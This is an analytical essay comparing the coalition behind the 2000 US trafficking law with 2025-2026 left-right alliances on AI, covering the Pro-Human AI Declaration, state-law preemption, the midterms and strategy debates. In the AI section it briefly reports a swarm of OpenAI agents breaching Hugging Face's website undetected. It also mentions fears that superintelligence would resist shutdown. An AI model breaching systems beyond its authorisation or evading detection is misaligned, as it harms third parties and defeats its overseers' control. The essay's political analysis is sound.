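The TIP Report was due by 30 June 2025. In September more than two dozen members of Congress wrote to Rubio to ask for it, and all those the news site NOTUS describes were Democrats. Beyer, Raskin and colleagues (2025) also asked him to staff the office properly. Republicans such as Smith would sponsor a trafficking bill with a Democrat, but apparently few or none would publicly criticise their own administration for neglecting the existing law. The State Department released the report on 29 September without the usual ceremony.

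The 2026 report came out even later, on 8 October. It places 20 governments in the lowest tier, including Afghanistan, Iran, Russia and Cuba, according to VOA's *US says Taliban failing to combat human trafficking in Afghanistan*. Hong Kong joined them after two years on the watch list. CNA's *Hong Kong rejects US downgrade to lowest tier in human trafficking report* says that officials there carried out about 12,100 screenings in 2025 without identifying anyone exploited inside the city. The State Department treated this as a failure of detection, while the Hong Kong government said that trafficking had never been common there. It also accused Washington of double standards because American police under-report cases. Jamaica and Japan had taken action in response to earlier bad grades, but Hong Kong first responded by rejecting its grade.

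### Who still acts together

Part of the old alliance survives in the campaign for H.R. 1144. Supporters listed in *Reps. Mfume, Smith Advocate for Passing the Frederick Douglass Trafficking Victims Prevention and Reauthorization Act* (Office of Rep. Kweisi Mfume, 2026) include Catholic Charities, the Christian organisation International Justice Mission, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which began as a religious campaign against pornography. The list also includes Rights4Girls and World Without Exploitation, which take a feminist abolitionist approach to prostitution, and Polaris, a large service and research organisation.

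The list does not include Planned Parenthood, the National Organization for Women or the National Association of Evangelicals, which were all visible in 2000, though they may not have been asked. No feminist organisation on it has comparable public standing, and nobody on it plays the role that Gloria Steinem and Charles Colson played together. At a 25th-anniversary meeting in December 2025, Marshall described the consensus of 2000 as "beset with fragilities".

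The groups that remain have chosen a bill they can support without saying whether adults should be free to sell sex or whether a trafficking victim should be able to get an abortion. It would pay for housing, job training and mental health care for survivors, teach people in schools to recognise trafficking, and keep track of sex offenders who travel abroad.

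## Left–right alliances on AI, 2025–2026

AI safety advocates fear that companies will build AI systems they cannot control. The most capable systems, called frontier models, already write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Advocates worry that criminals or hostile governments will use them to develop weapons or attack computer networks. They worry even more about superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at almost everything, because it might pursue aims nobody intended and stop anyone from switching it off. Some think it would kill everyone on Earth. The fear of losing control became less hypothetical in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, breached the website of another company, Hugging Face. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that nobody detected the agents working together.

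For years AI safety advocates worked mostly inside AI companies, research institutes and governments. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late-2025 article in the AI politics publication Transformer, credits this "inside game" with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and parts of the European Union's AI Act. Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. The advocates needed allies whom politicians had reason to fear, and found them on both the left and the right.

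### The partners and their reasons

Unions joined mainly over jobs. The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, wants stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, had already drawn up rules for AI in schools. She told Nguyen (2026, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*) that teachers alone could put only so much pressure on lawmakers, but that lawmakers would get nervous if other unions, churches and some political opponents joined them.

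Parents came because chatbots had harmed their children. Megan Garcia's son died by suicide after interacting with one. She told Curi (*Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, 2026) that she wanted Congress to protect children from social media as well as AI, and that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety.

Some religious leaders object to AI on theological grounds. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that many religious Christians regard AI as a "false god". Others are concerned about the family. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of trying to supplant it. Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, which lobbied for the trafficking bill in 1999, also became involved.

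Progressives such as Senator Bernie Sanders object that a few billionaires are making decisions that affect everyone. Populist conservatives dislike the same billionaires for other reasons. Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021, complains that they banned Trump from their platforms and silenced people who questioned official accounts of COVID. Many Trump supporters also oppose building data centres near their homes.

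The right is divided over AI. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) summarises a January 2026 interview in which a White House correspondent described four coalitions competing for Trump's attention. One, led by the investor Marc Andreessen, wanted faster development, and the other three had united against it.

Few of these partners treat extinction as their main concern about AI, and most of the public doesn't either. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, cites a 2025 poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. The allies could bring safety advocates members, congregations and votes, but most of these supporters had joined over other issues.

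### The moratorium on state laws

The allies won their first big victory in July 2025. Trump's main tax and spending bill included a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. This was a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, but Congress had no broad AI law to replace the state laws. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

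Anton Leicht, an AI policy commentator sympathetic to safety advocates, gives the populist right much of the credit for defeating the moratorium. In his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he writes that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee channelled public opposition to it. He thinks this worked because senators believed the opposition was genuine. He says the contribution of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt frontier AI development, was tiny by comparison.

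Opponents of the moratorium only needed to agree that state legislatures should remain free to act. A union could want states to protect workers, a parent could want them to restrict chatbots, and a safety advocate could want them to regulate frontier models, without anyone having to choose between these proposals.

The industry responded in August 2025, when investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* puts the network's funding at more than $100 million and names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the main backers.

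Supporters of preemption kept trying but failed to get it into the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order telling the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), both Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed the order.

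### The superintelligence statement and the New Orleans meeting

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, did the most to organise this opposition into an alliance. It was already known for a 2023 open letter calling on AI companies to pause their most advanced training for six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk.

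In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Such different people could easily sign the statement because it didn't specify which government would enforce a ban, or how.

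The institute then brought the two sides together in person. Its co-founder Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, invited people to a trial meeting in Manhattan and then to a larger one at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. Nguyen dates the New Orleans meeting to early January 2026, but the organiser's own event page, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), gives 26–28 January.

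About 90 people came, without knowing who else would be there until they entered the room. The organiser's page lists staff from the Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, Bannon's programme *War Room*, PauseAI US and the Women's Media Center, a feminist organisation. No one from the AI industry was invited. Emilia Javorsky of FLI told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because companies' size and money let them dominate such meetings. The institute had done the opposite in 2017 at Asilomar in California, where Musk, Sam Altman and other industry leaders endorsed 23 principles for AI research.

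Joe Allen, a former *War Room* reporter, said people at the New Orleans meeting agreed surprisingly fast, though political tensions remained. They opposed weapons controlled by AI alone, chatbots that exploit children's attachment, and legal personhood for AI. Every proposal won approval from at least 94 percent of those present. That figure is less impressive because the institute had chosen the guests, but it chose them from organisations that rarely agree.

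### The declaration

The institute released the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on 4 March. Hardin (2026), in the institute's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, counts 33 principles, which matches the published text. An Agence France-Presse report, TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, counts 34. The version on the New Orleans page also has 34 because it repeats the principle on honesty about what AI systems can do, which may explain the discrepancy.

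The principles fall under five headings: human control, concentration of power, protecting human experience, liberty, and corporate responsibility. Safety advocates got a proposed ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and "strong public buy-in", and a requirement for off-switches. Parents got proposals for testing chatbots before release, as drugs are tested, and for criminal penalties for executives responsible for the worst products aimed at children. Religious groups got a principle that AI should not replace families or faith communities, and progressives got opposition to monopolies and bailouts.

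More than 900 people and 313 organisations have since signed. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed with a separate statement that it supported the "spirit" of the principles and thought work must be central to any debate about AI. It added eight demands, including collective bargaining and copyright protection, which the joint text does not mention. The joint text also leaves out data centres and does not address whether Congress, the president or the states should make the rules. The last omission mattered most because Congress was about to take up that question.

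The institute also paid for a poll of 1,004 likely voters. Eighty percent chose keeping humans in charge, "with strong oversight and limits", while 10 percent chose fast, lightly regulated AI. Sixty-nine percent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until developers could prove it safe. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*'s website reports that most Trump voters and most Harris voters avoided the fast option on every issue. The poll is decent evidence that opinion on AI does not follow party lines, but weaker evidence of how much people care. Few people would choose "lightly regulated" over "humans in charge" when the options are worded that way, and the sponsor wanted them to choose human control.

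### Humans First

Humans First, an attempt to build a single left–right organisation, failed within weeks. It grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and held a town hall in a New York church in March 2026. Allen represented Trump's supporters there, and Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, had become known in the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. Spitfire News reports that the organisers mostly kept divisive subjects, such as online age checks, off the stage.

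A month later, Humans First became a group for "grassroots conservatives", with Kremer in charge. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the original plan was a great idea in theory, but the left and right use different language and work in completely different ways.

Critics on the right suspected another motive. The project's early money had come from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation was closely linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has long funded work on AI risk. One conservative publisher said the group had repackaged a regulatory programme to sell it to conservatives. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had given the Center for AI Safety nothing for several years and that her group had taken no money from him.

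The conservative version of the group did get attention. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to test and approve powerful AI models before companies release them. An FLI poll that week found that 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government testing. But Fortune reported the same week that technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI.

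### The dispute over the Great American AI Act

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of a federal AI law. It included much of what safety advocates had asked for and a provision that most of their allies hated.

The safety rules would apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models. They would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a model that helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or acted dangerously without meaningful human oversight. Every six months, licensed outside auditors with full access to records,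 staff and systems would check whether each company was following its plan. Companies would also have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. They could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the rules.

In exchange, states could not regulate how companies develop AI models. They could still regulate how people use AI and would keep their laws on privacy, civil rights, labour and child sexual abuse material. California would lose its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of its law on watermarks for AI-generated content. The federal rules would also replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The audits and the preemption would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

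Obernolte and Trahan's proposal therefore differed greatly from the 2025 moratorium, which would have covered far more state law, lasted ten years and offered no federal safety rules. Unions and many safety advocates still rejected the proposal. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, told MeriTalk that she would applaud serious regulation but that tying states' hands was "not acceptable" (*House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a prominent safety group, called the proposal "a generational mistake".

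ARI later ran advertisements against Trahan. In *The Flood*, a July 2026 essay, Leicht writes that they did not mention the draft's safety rules but emphasized preemption, which they linked to murders and school shootings. One ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht liked the draft, so his account is not neutral, but he attributes two sensible reasons to its opponents. They expected state laws and growing public concern to force Congress to offer better terms later. They had also committed themselves to the alliance that defeated the moratorium, and most of its members would never give up state laws for rules about catastrophic risk. Accepting the draft would have meant abandoning the unions and parents they had won with a year earlier.

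Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group also objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". An advocate could reasonably hesitate to swap permanent state laws for federal ones with an expiry date. But independent auditors with access to a company's systems might find problems that a published safety plan would not reveal.

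Leicht does not think the draft would have passed in any case. He is more worried that politicians who take AI risk seriously but disagree with the alliance about something else will learn to expect an advertising campaign against them if they propose a compromise.

Another Republican proposal, Blackburn's draft of March 2026, might be closer to what the allies want. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* compares it with the House draft. Blackburn's draft would override state laws only where they conflict with it. It includes a bill on children's online safety and another protecting performers' voices and likenesses. It would also require audits of some AI systems for political bias, which appeals more to conservatives than to unions.

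Obernolte and Trahan later split up their draft. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in July the House Science Committee approved 11 bills that contained most of it. The rules on catastrophic risk are in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to another committee. By mid-September, none of the bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

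### Sanders and Bannon in September 2026

FLI held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. The speakers included Sanders, Bannon, Blackburn and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Walter Kim, Garcia, Weingarten and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco also spoke, as did Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the AI company Anthropic over safety fears.

Three days before the assembly, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced systems, and Altman and Musk quickly endorsed his call. But the day before the assembly, Trump dismissed the existential fears as "a hoax". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, was open to some guardrails but ruled out a moratorium on development because he thought the United States would lose to China. According to NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share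 a stage*, he also thought companies, rather than Congress, should police safety.

Bannon spoke right after Sanders and praised his summary of the risk. Both men thought AI could be catastrophic and attacked the power of AI billionaires. Sanders compared the companies' promises to easing off the accelerator while driving toward a cliff. Bannon said their executives wanted to keep the profits while the public bore the risk.

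Sanders and Bannon disagreed about who should act. Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law and planned to introduce a ban on superintelligence the following week. Bannon wanted Trump to use his executive powers, because legislation would be "enormously complicated" and slow. The disagreement reflected their opinions of Trump, whose ignorance about AI Sanders called "truly embarrassing". Passing a law would require support from Republicans who did not want to defy Trump, and he would have to take the danger seriously before he issued an executive order.

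### Money and results in the November midterms

AI-focused groups spent heavily on a general election for the first time in the midterms of 3 November 2026. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by their super PACs, $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from groups that favour stricter rules. Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, took her figures from federal filings and press reports up to 6 November, when a few races were still undecided.

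The groups that favour stricter rules do not all trust each other. Public First, the largest safety network, is closely connected to ARI and supported candidates of both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together are more populist and mainly attacked candidates they considered too friendly to the industry. Guardrails Alliance, whose donors include AI workers and the teachers' union, wants to make AI money "politically toxic", even though its ally Public First relies on that money.

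| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (safety) | Backed four winners | Backed one winner and four losers |
| Leading the Future (industry) | Backed Jared Moskowitz of Florida, who won | Lost the three competitive races it chose, all with Republicans |
| Tomorrow Together (populist) | No targets | Opposed six, all of whom lost |
| Guardrails Alliance (populist) | Opposed one, who lost | Opposed four, all of whom lost |

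The table lists the general-election results that Gage describes. It omits Leading the Future's other wins, which came in safe seats. The two populist groups' 11 victories involved ten candidates because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.

These results are weak evidence of whether AI money or AI policy moved voters. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so groups that backed Democrats or attacked Republicans would have done well whatever their adverts were about. Public First's record fits this pattern, because its Republicans should have done better if its money or message had been decisive. A Democratic wave is less able to explain the loss of Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, the one Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance helped to defeat, but that is only one race.

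A June primary, held before the wave, was a more clear-cut contest, and the result disappointed safety advocates. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had made AI safety central to his campaign for Congress, lost despite heavy spending by Public First to elect him. Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat him, but Leicht points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, had been the favourite from the start.

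Local votes on data centres give better evidence of views on AI itself, because voters could judge them separately from the parties. The industry lost 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota. That suggests opposition among both Democrats and Republicans. But voters may have been thinking about electricity prices, water or noise, so the results do not show support for audits of frontier models or a ban on superintelligence.

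The safety side also came out of the elections with fewer Republican allies than it had tried to elect. Carson, speaking for Public First, said, "We showed our might." Leading the Future still had more than $20 million and was already looking ahead to 2028.

### The strategists' debate

Some safety advocates had doubted from the start that they should build a mass movement. In his September 2025 essay, Leicht argued that movements need a fixed demand, while good AI policy keeps changing with the technology. Britain's campaign to leave the European Union could unite people with very different motives because it had one simple aim. A movement to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would already have been obsolete.

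He also thought supporters would find it hard to tell whether they were winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and use the count to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Without such a measure, a movement would drift towards more popular causes, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies.

Leicht also warned that if wealthy safety donors paid to create a movement, opponents could dismiss even genuine public concern as artificial and blame respectable researchers for the behaviour of protesters. He argued that politicians had taken opposition to the moratorium seriously because it looked spontaneous. He preferred small groups with a narrow constituency, such as Encode, which combined youth advocacy with work against child sexual abuse material.

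Events have supported parts of this argument. Humans First faced almost exactly the accusations he had predicted. The advertisements against Trahan used child deaths to oppose an AI safety bill, which looks like the drift he feared. But the alliance also repeatedly helped stop preemption, and expert lobbying alone would probably not have produced a 99–1 vote.

Transformer's 2026 article argues for a broader base. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March drew at most a couple of hundred people, most of them white men, carrying signs with technical demands that few outsiders would understand. Alex McCoy, then responsible for the left side of Humans First, argued that Congress will write AI laws anyway and that organised groups will decide what goes into them. If safety advocates stay out of politics, he said, their concerns "will be left out".

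On this view, concerns about jobs, surveillance and children lead people to worry about existential risk. Someone who already thinks a few companies have too much power can easily come to fear that those companies will lose control of what they build. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, called these issues "side roads" to the same destination. In response to Leicht's fear of dilution, the article cites the poll that ranked existential risk last. If the public cares least about extinction, safety advocates may need other people's causes to get it discussed at all.

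Sherman's career illustrates the risk of popular campaigning. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public outreach and parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and the man police arrested had posted in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. The article argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do, which is plausible but hard to test.

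A shared goal would make a broad alliance easier to manage. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer in 2025 that climate campaigners can use very different tactics because they all want to limit global warming. She was unsure whether people worried about AI could agree on a similar goal. Sanders and Bannon came closest to one with a ban on superintelligence, but for many of their allies that is one goal among many.

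In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht had suggested a different structure, in which separate organisations would pursue each audience and disagree in public, so that one group's failure would not discredit the others. He argued that appeals to different allies can undermine each other. A safety group that sounds like a union may win over displaced workers but put off national security officials, who will suspect it of wanting to slow technology down for left-wing reasons.

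By July 2026 he thought the opposite had happened. A handful of organisations had tied themselves to the anti-preemption alliance, and he worried that politicians who championed safety would end up acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat". Employees of AI companies were about to become rich when their employers went public, and many would want to spend some of that money on politics. If it all went through the same few groups, opponents could attack safety as one faction's cause, and candidates who disagreed with that faction about labour or technology policy would have no other safety group to turn to.

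He acknowledged a serious counterargument, that safety advocates should stay with their strongest partners. On this view, Democrats are likely to lead any effort to regulate technology, and no Democrat can build a majority against unions, parents and industry at once. Democrats' large House gains in the midterms strengthen this argument but do not settle the question, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them.

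PauseAI US was also anxious to avoid becoming partisan. One of its directors, Felix de Simone, had worked on climate policy and seen it divide the parties, and he wanted to avoid the same outcome for AI "at all costs". *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), a short post published on the forum LessWrong on 30 November, argued that such fears are overstated when the public already supports a cause. It says that a politician who adopts a popular position gains from it without making the position less popular. The post cites Trump's retreats on tariffs and on federal operations in Minneapolis, both after fierce partisan criticism, and the right-wing commentators who agreed with Sanders when he opposed a brand of surveillance camera.

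The examples show that partisan attacks can work, but the writer chose them because they fit, and climate policy is an obvious counterexample. Voters also knew what tariffs cost them, while most have no direct experience of the risks from frontier models and may take their opinion from politicians they trust. The writer does not advise giving up on Republicans, and also wants donors to fund right-wing groups that work on AI risk, because Trump may be the only person able to order a freeze on frontier development and will resist anything he thinks would hurt the stock market.

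## Four explanations of the alliance and what each implies for AI

There are four plausible explanations for how evangelicals and feminists worked together on the TVPA. Skilled go-betweens may have made it possible. The two sides may have remained opponents who pursued the same goal, never forming a real coalition. They may have agreed about more than they admitted, especially about punishment. Or the law's wording may have let each side believe it had won. The evidence for all four comes from campaigns about sex and human rights, so any implications for AI are inferences.

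### Brokers and the soft middle

The anonymous coalition member who talked of capturing "the soft middle" was describing a strategy that depends on brokers to unite the two ends of the political spectrum, in the hope that moderate members of Congress will follow.

In *Building Alliances to Save Lives*, a 2004 interview with David Neff, Allen Hertzke said Jewish leaders were essential as brokers because liberal Democrats would listen to them. Rabbi David Saperstein could talk to Paul Wellstone about Chris Smith's bill. Michael Horowitz got on well with evangelical leaders and could also talk to feminists. Brokers also had to win over their own side. Hertzke said some evangelical leaders would be very uncomfortable in any coalition that included someone like Barbara Boxer, a Democratic senator known for defending abortion rights, even if its purpose was to stop child prostitution.

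The TVPA's history shows that brokers could connect the two sides. It is less clear that this won over moderates, many of whom probably needed little persuading to vote against slavery. The Clinton administration objected to the sanctions, and some conservatives objected to letting more immigrants stay. Endorsements from Colson and Steinem did not remove these objections, so the bill's sponsors accepted a broad presidential waiver and a cap on visas.

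Horowitz's other campaigns are a useful check because he tried the same method on different subjects. WORLD's *Screaming people awake* lists enslaved Christians in Sudan and raped prisoners in the United States among his causes. It also credits him with uniting Steinem and Colson, and Planned Parenthood and the National Association of Evangelicals, behind the religious freedom law, but those pairings belong to the trafficking campaign. The magazine seems to have mixed up the two campaigns, which makes it look as if a single coalition moved from law to law.

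Hertzke told Neff that there were "floating coalitions" whose members changed with the subject, rather than a single coalition. On Sudan, Horowitz worked with Joe Madison, a Black radio host. They chained themselves up in protest on Good Friday 2001, according to *Quiz Yourself on Recent Movements--and a Great Book* (2006), a review of Hertzke's book by the blogger Another Pen for Western Culture. On prison rape, Colson's years of work with prisoners gave him credibility with Senator Ted Kennedy, a leading liberal. On North Korea, Korean American churches supplied much of the new energy.

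Congress passed a law on each subject: the Sudan Peace Act in 2002, the Prison Rape Elimination Act in 2003 and the North Korean Human Rights Act in 2004. That is an impressive record, even allowing for people's tendency to remember successful campaigns best. But it doesn't fully support Horowitz's belief that the coalition is the lasting product of a campaign. Hertzke thought evangelical and Jewish groups were the enduring part of the coalition. Feminists stayed with trafficking, and Hertzke doesn't mention them in the other campaigns.

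Brokers were also little help when the allies disagreed about tactics. In early 2004, Sudan's government was negotiating peace with the south while a new war spread in Darfur, in the west. Some religious activists wanted war crimes trials. Others, including a group in Midland, Texas, were talking directly to Sudanese officials and feared for the peace deal. They all wanted to save lives but disagreed about whose lives to put at risk, and Hertzke said the movement had no clear strategy for months.

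The Future of Life Institute (FLI) plays roughly the same role in AI politics that Horowitz played, because it invites people who would not invite each other. But Laura Lederer was already a veteran feminist when she approached other feminists, while FLI comes from the AI safety world and has its own demand, a ban on superintelligence. A union or church may reasonably wonder whether FLI is representing its concerns or recruiting it to support someone else's.

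The AI allies have won over moderates at least once, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium on state AI laws. At that time, the allies on the left and right both wanted Congress to leave the states alone. When Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a compromise, unions and safety groups attacked it. The TVPA's organisers won over moderates with a bill that both sides supported, whereas the AI allies have mostly worked together against bills that moderates wrote. They would need a bill of their own to test Horowitz's method properly, but Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon disagree about whether to start with Congress.

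### Cooperation between opponents

Scholars of social movements have found that organisations usually form coalitions when their beliefs are compatible. A common threat can also bring groups together, but rarely across a deep divide. In *Rethinking Coalitions*, the sociologist Nancy Whittier argues that the feminists and conservatives who fought pornography in the 1980s, often cited as an exception, were not a coalition.

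She classifies relationships between movements by whether their beliefs and identities fit together and by how they interact:

| | Compatible | Neutral | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interact towards a shared goal | Coalition | Pragmatic coalition | Collaborative adversarial movements |
| No direct interaction | Spillover | Disengaged | Détente |
| Work against each other | Niche competitors | Pragmatic opponents | Opposing movements |

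Collaborative adversaries share a goal on one issue but oppose each other's wider aims. They lack most of what holds a coalition together, such as mutual friends, an agreed way of presenting the issue, shared resources and rules for working together. They also keep their distance because their own movements may see cooperation as betrayal.

Feminists and Christian conservatives campaigned against pornography in similar ways but mostly separately. Feminists led tours of red-light districts, and conservatives picketed 7-Eleven shops that sold pornographic magazines. Whittier found no joint protests. The papers of San Francisco's main feminist anti-pornography group contain no correspondence with its conservative counterparts.

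Antipornography feminists and conservatives came closest to cooperating in city politics. In 1983 Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin wrote a model ordinance that would let women sue the makers and distributors of pornography for violating their civil rights. Feminists campaigned for it in Minneapolis, where Gloria Steinem lobbied council members. In Indianapolis the sponsor was Beulah Coughenour, an antifeminist Republican, and conservative Christian groups brought their members to a crucial vote while local feminists stayed away. MacKinnon helped with the wording there but worked mostly behind the scenes, and some council members thought she was a conservative. Coughenour told a journalist that working with radical feminists was "very dangerous". The mayor of Minneapolis vetoed the ordinance, and the courts struck down the Indianapolis one.

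In Washington the two sides hardly cooperated. Whittier examined 27 congressional hearings on pornography between 1981 and 1991. Each side supplied 13 witnesses, but only one hearing included both. Twelve of the conservatives represented organisations, compared with four of the feminists, so the conservatives could claim members and build lasting ties with congressional staff. For a few years the conservatives borrowed the feminist argument that pornography harms women, then largely dropped it as the feminist campaign faded. The two sides also wanted different laws. Conservatives favoured obscenity prosecutions, which the feminists opposed because obscenity law did not focus on harm to women.

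Whittier concludes that these relationships are unstable and that their results usually favour the side with stronger allies. In the 1980s that side was the conservatives, who had allies in the Reagan administration.

She lists trafficking among the issues that produce such relationships but does not study it in detail. Much of the TVPA campaign fits her description. The two sides gave different reasons, sent separate letters and quarrelled in public over the Colson–Bennett column. Another Pen for Western Culture recounts that in October 2000 William Bennett spoke for the bill in a Senate caucus room, and the next speaker read out a statement from Steinem. This let Steinem support the bill without appearing alongside Bennett.

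The Bush years also fit Whittier's prediction about the stronger side. From 2006 the Catholic bishops ran federal services for trafficking victims and did not pay for contraception or abortion. Planned Parenthood is very unlikely to have wanted this result when its president backed Smith's bill.

In other respects the TVPA allies were closer than the term "collaborative adversaries" implies. They supported a single bill, and Lederer, unlike the go-betweens in Indianapolis, knew people on both sides before she began recruiting. They also grew closer over time. By 2007 Steinem and MacKinnon had signed the same letter to the Justice Department as Horowitz and Beverly LaHaye of Concerned Women for America.

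Whittier thinks opponents can become a full coalition only if they change their beliefs or break with their own movements. Donna Hughes, a women's studies professor and veteran of the anti-pornography campaign, came close to doing both. The Public Eye calls her a neoconservative and quotes an article in which she told feminists to "stop demonizing" conservative and religious groups. But Kim Gandy, who also signed the 2007 letter, was president of the National Organization for Women and had done neither. The most likely explanation is that people can be opponents on abortion and real allies on prostitution. Whittier's categories compare the general beliefs of whole movements, so they describe such alliances poorly.

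Experience may have helped too. Dorchen Leidholdt, who testified against pornography at a Senate hearing in 1984, was among the feminists who signed the January 2000 letter. She and others had already seen feminists attack each other for working near conservatives. That may have made them less afraid to work near conservatives again and more careful to write their own letters.

Most of the AI allies are not opponents in Whittier's sense. A teachers' union and a safety institute have different concerns but no major disagreement, so she would probably call theirs a pragmatic coalition. Sanders and Bannon are opponents, and they have appeared at the same event without a bill they both support, the reverse of what Steinem and Bennett did. Appearing together gets attention, but it exposes each of them to criticism from his own side before either has achieved anything. Humans First had that problem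 within weeks.

If Whittier is right about the stronger side, the partners with allies in government will get most of what the AI alliance wins. Under Trump, protection for children from chatbots, or the audits for political bias in Marsha Blackburn's draft, could come long before collective bargaining over AI. Unions that sign a joint declaration should not assume that Congress will enact their part of it.

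### Agreement about punishment

In *Sex, Trafficking, and the Politics of Freedom*, Elizabeth Bernstein (2012) doubts that the alliance was so unlikely. She argues that both sides had come to see police and prisons as the main way to get justice for women. She calls the feminist version of this view "carceral feminism" and the application of the same policies abroad "militarized humanitarianism". She rejects the ideas that only sympathy for slaves united the allies and that they shared old-fashioned views of sex.

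According to Bernstein, both movements had changed. Many feminists of the 1970s wanted to improve women's economic position, but by the 1990s feminist campaigns against rape and domestic violence relied heavily on arrest and prosecution. Younger evangelicals were focusing less on abortion and gay marriage and more on what they called social justice, which they largely understood as criminal justice. She thinks the two groups also had similar sexual ideals. Both valued equality in marriage and at work, and saw prostitution as the opposite of that.

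Her evidence comes from interviews with activists, religious leaders and officials, and from watching them at policy meetings, in federal courthouses and at rescue projects. At a Hudson Institute panel on pimping, Lederer, Leidholdt and Hughes spoke to people from conservative organisations and were applauded frequently. At a screening of *Very Young Girls*, a documentary about teenagers in street prostitution in New York, audience members wanted pimps locked up indefinitely and physically attacked.

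Among evangelical groups, Bernstein studied the International Justice Mission, which had more than 80 paid staff and worked in 14 countries. Its male employees posed as customers in brothels, then helped the local police raid them. A 23-year-old evangelical activist told her that part of the issue's appeal was its "sexiness", since a television news programme would cover trafficking but would struggle to cover abortion in the same way. A founding member of Equality Now said the issue appealed to feminists because presenting prostitution as the trafficking of women overseas let them fight the battles they had been losing at home without opposition from other feminists.

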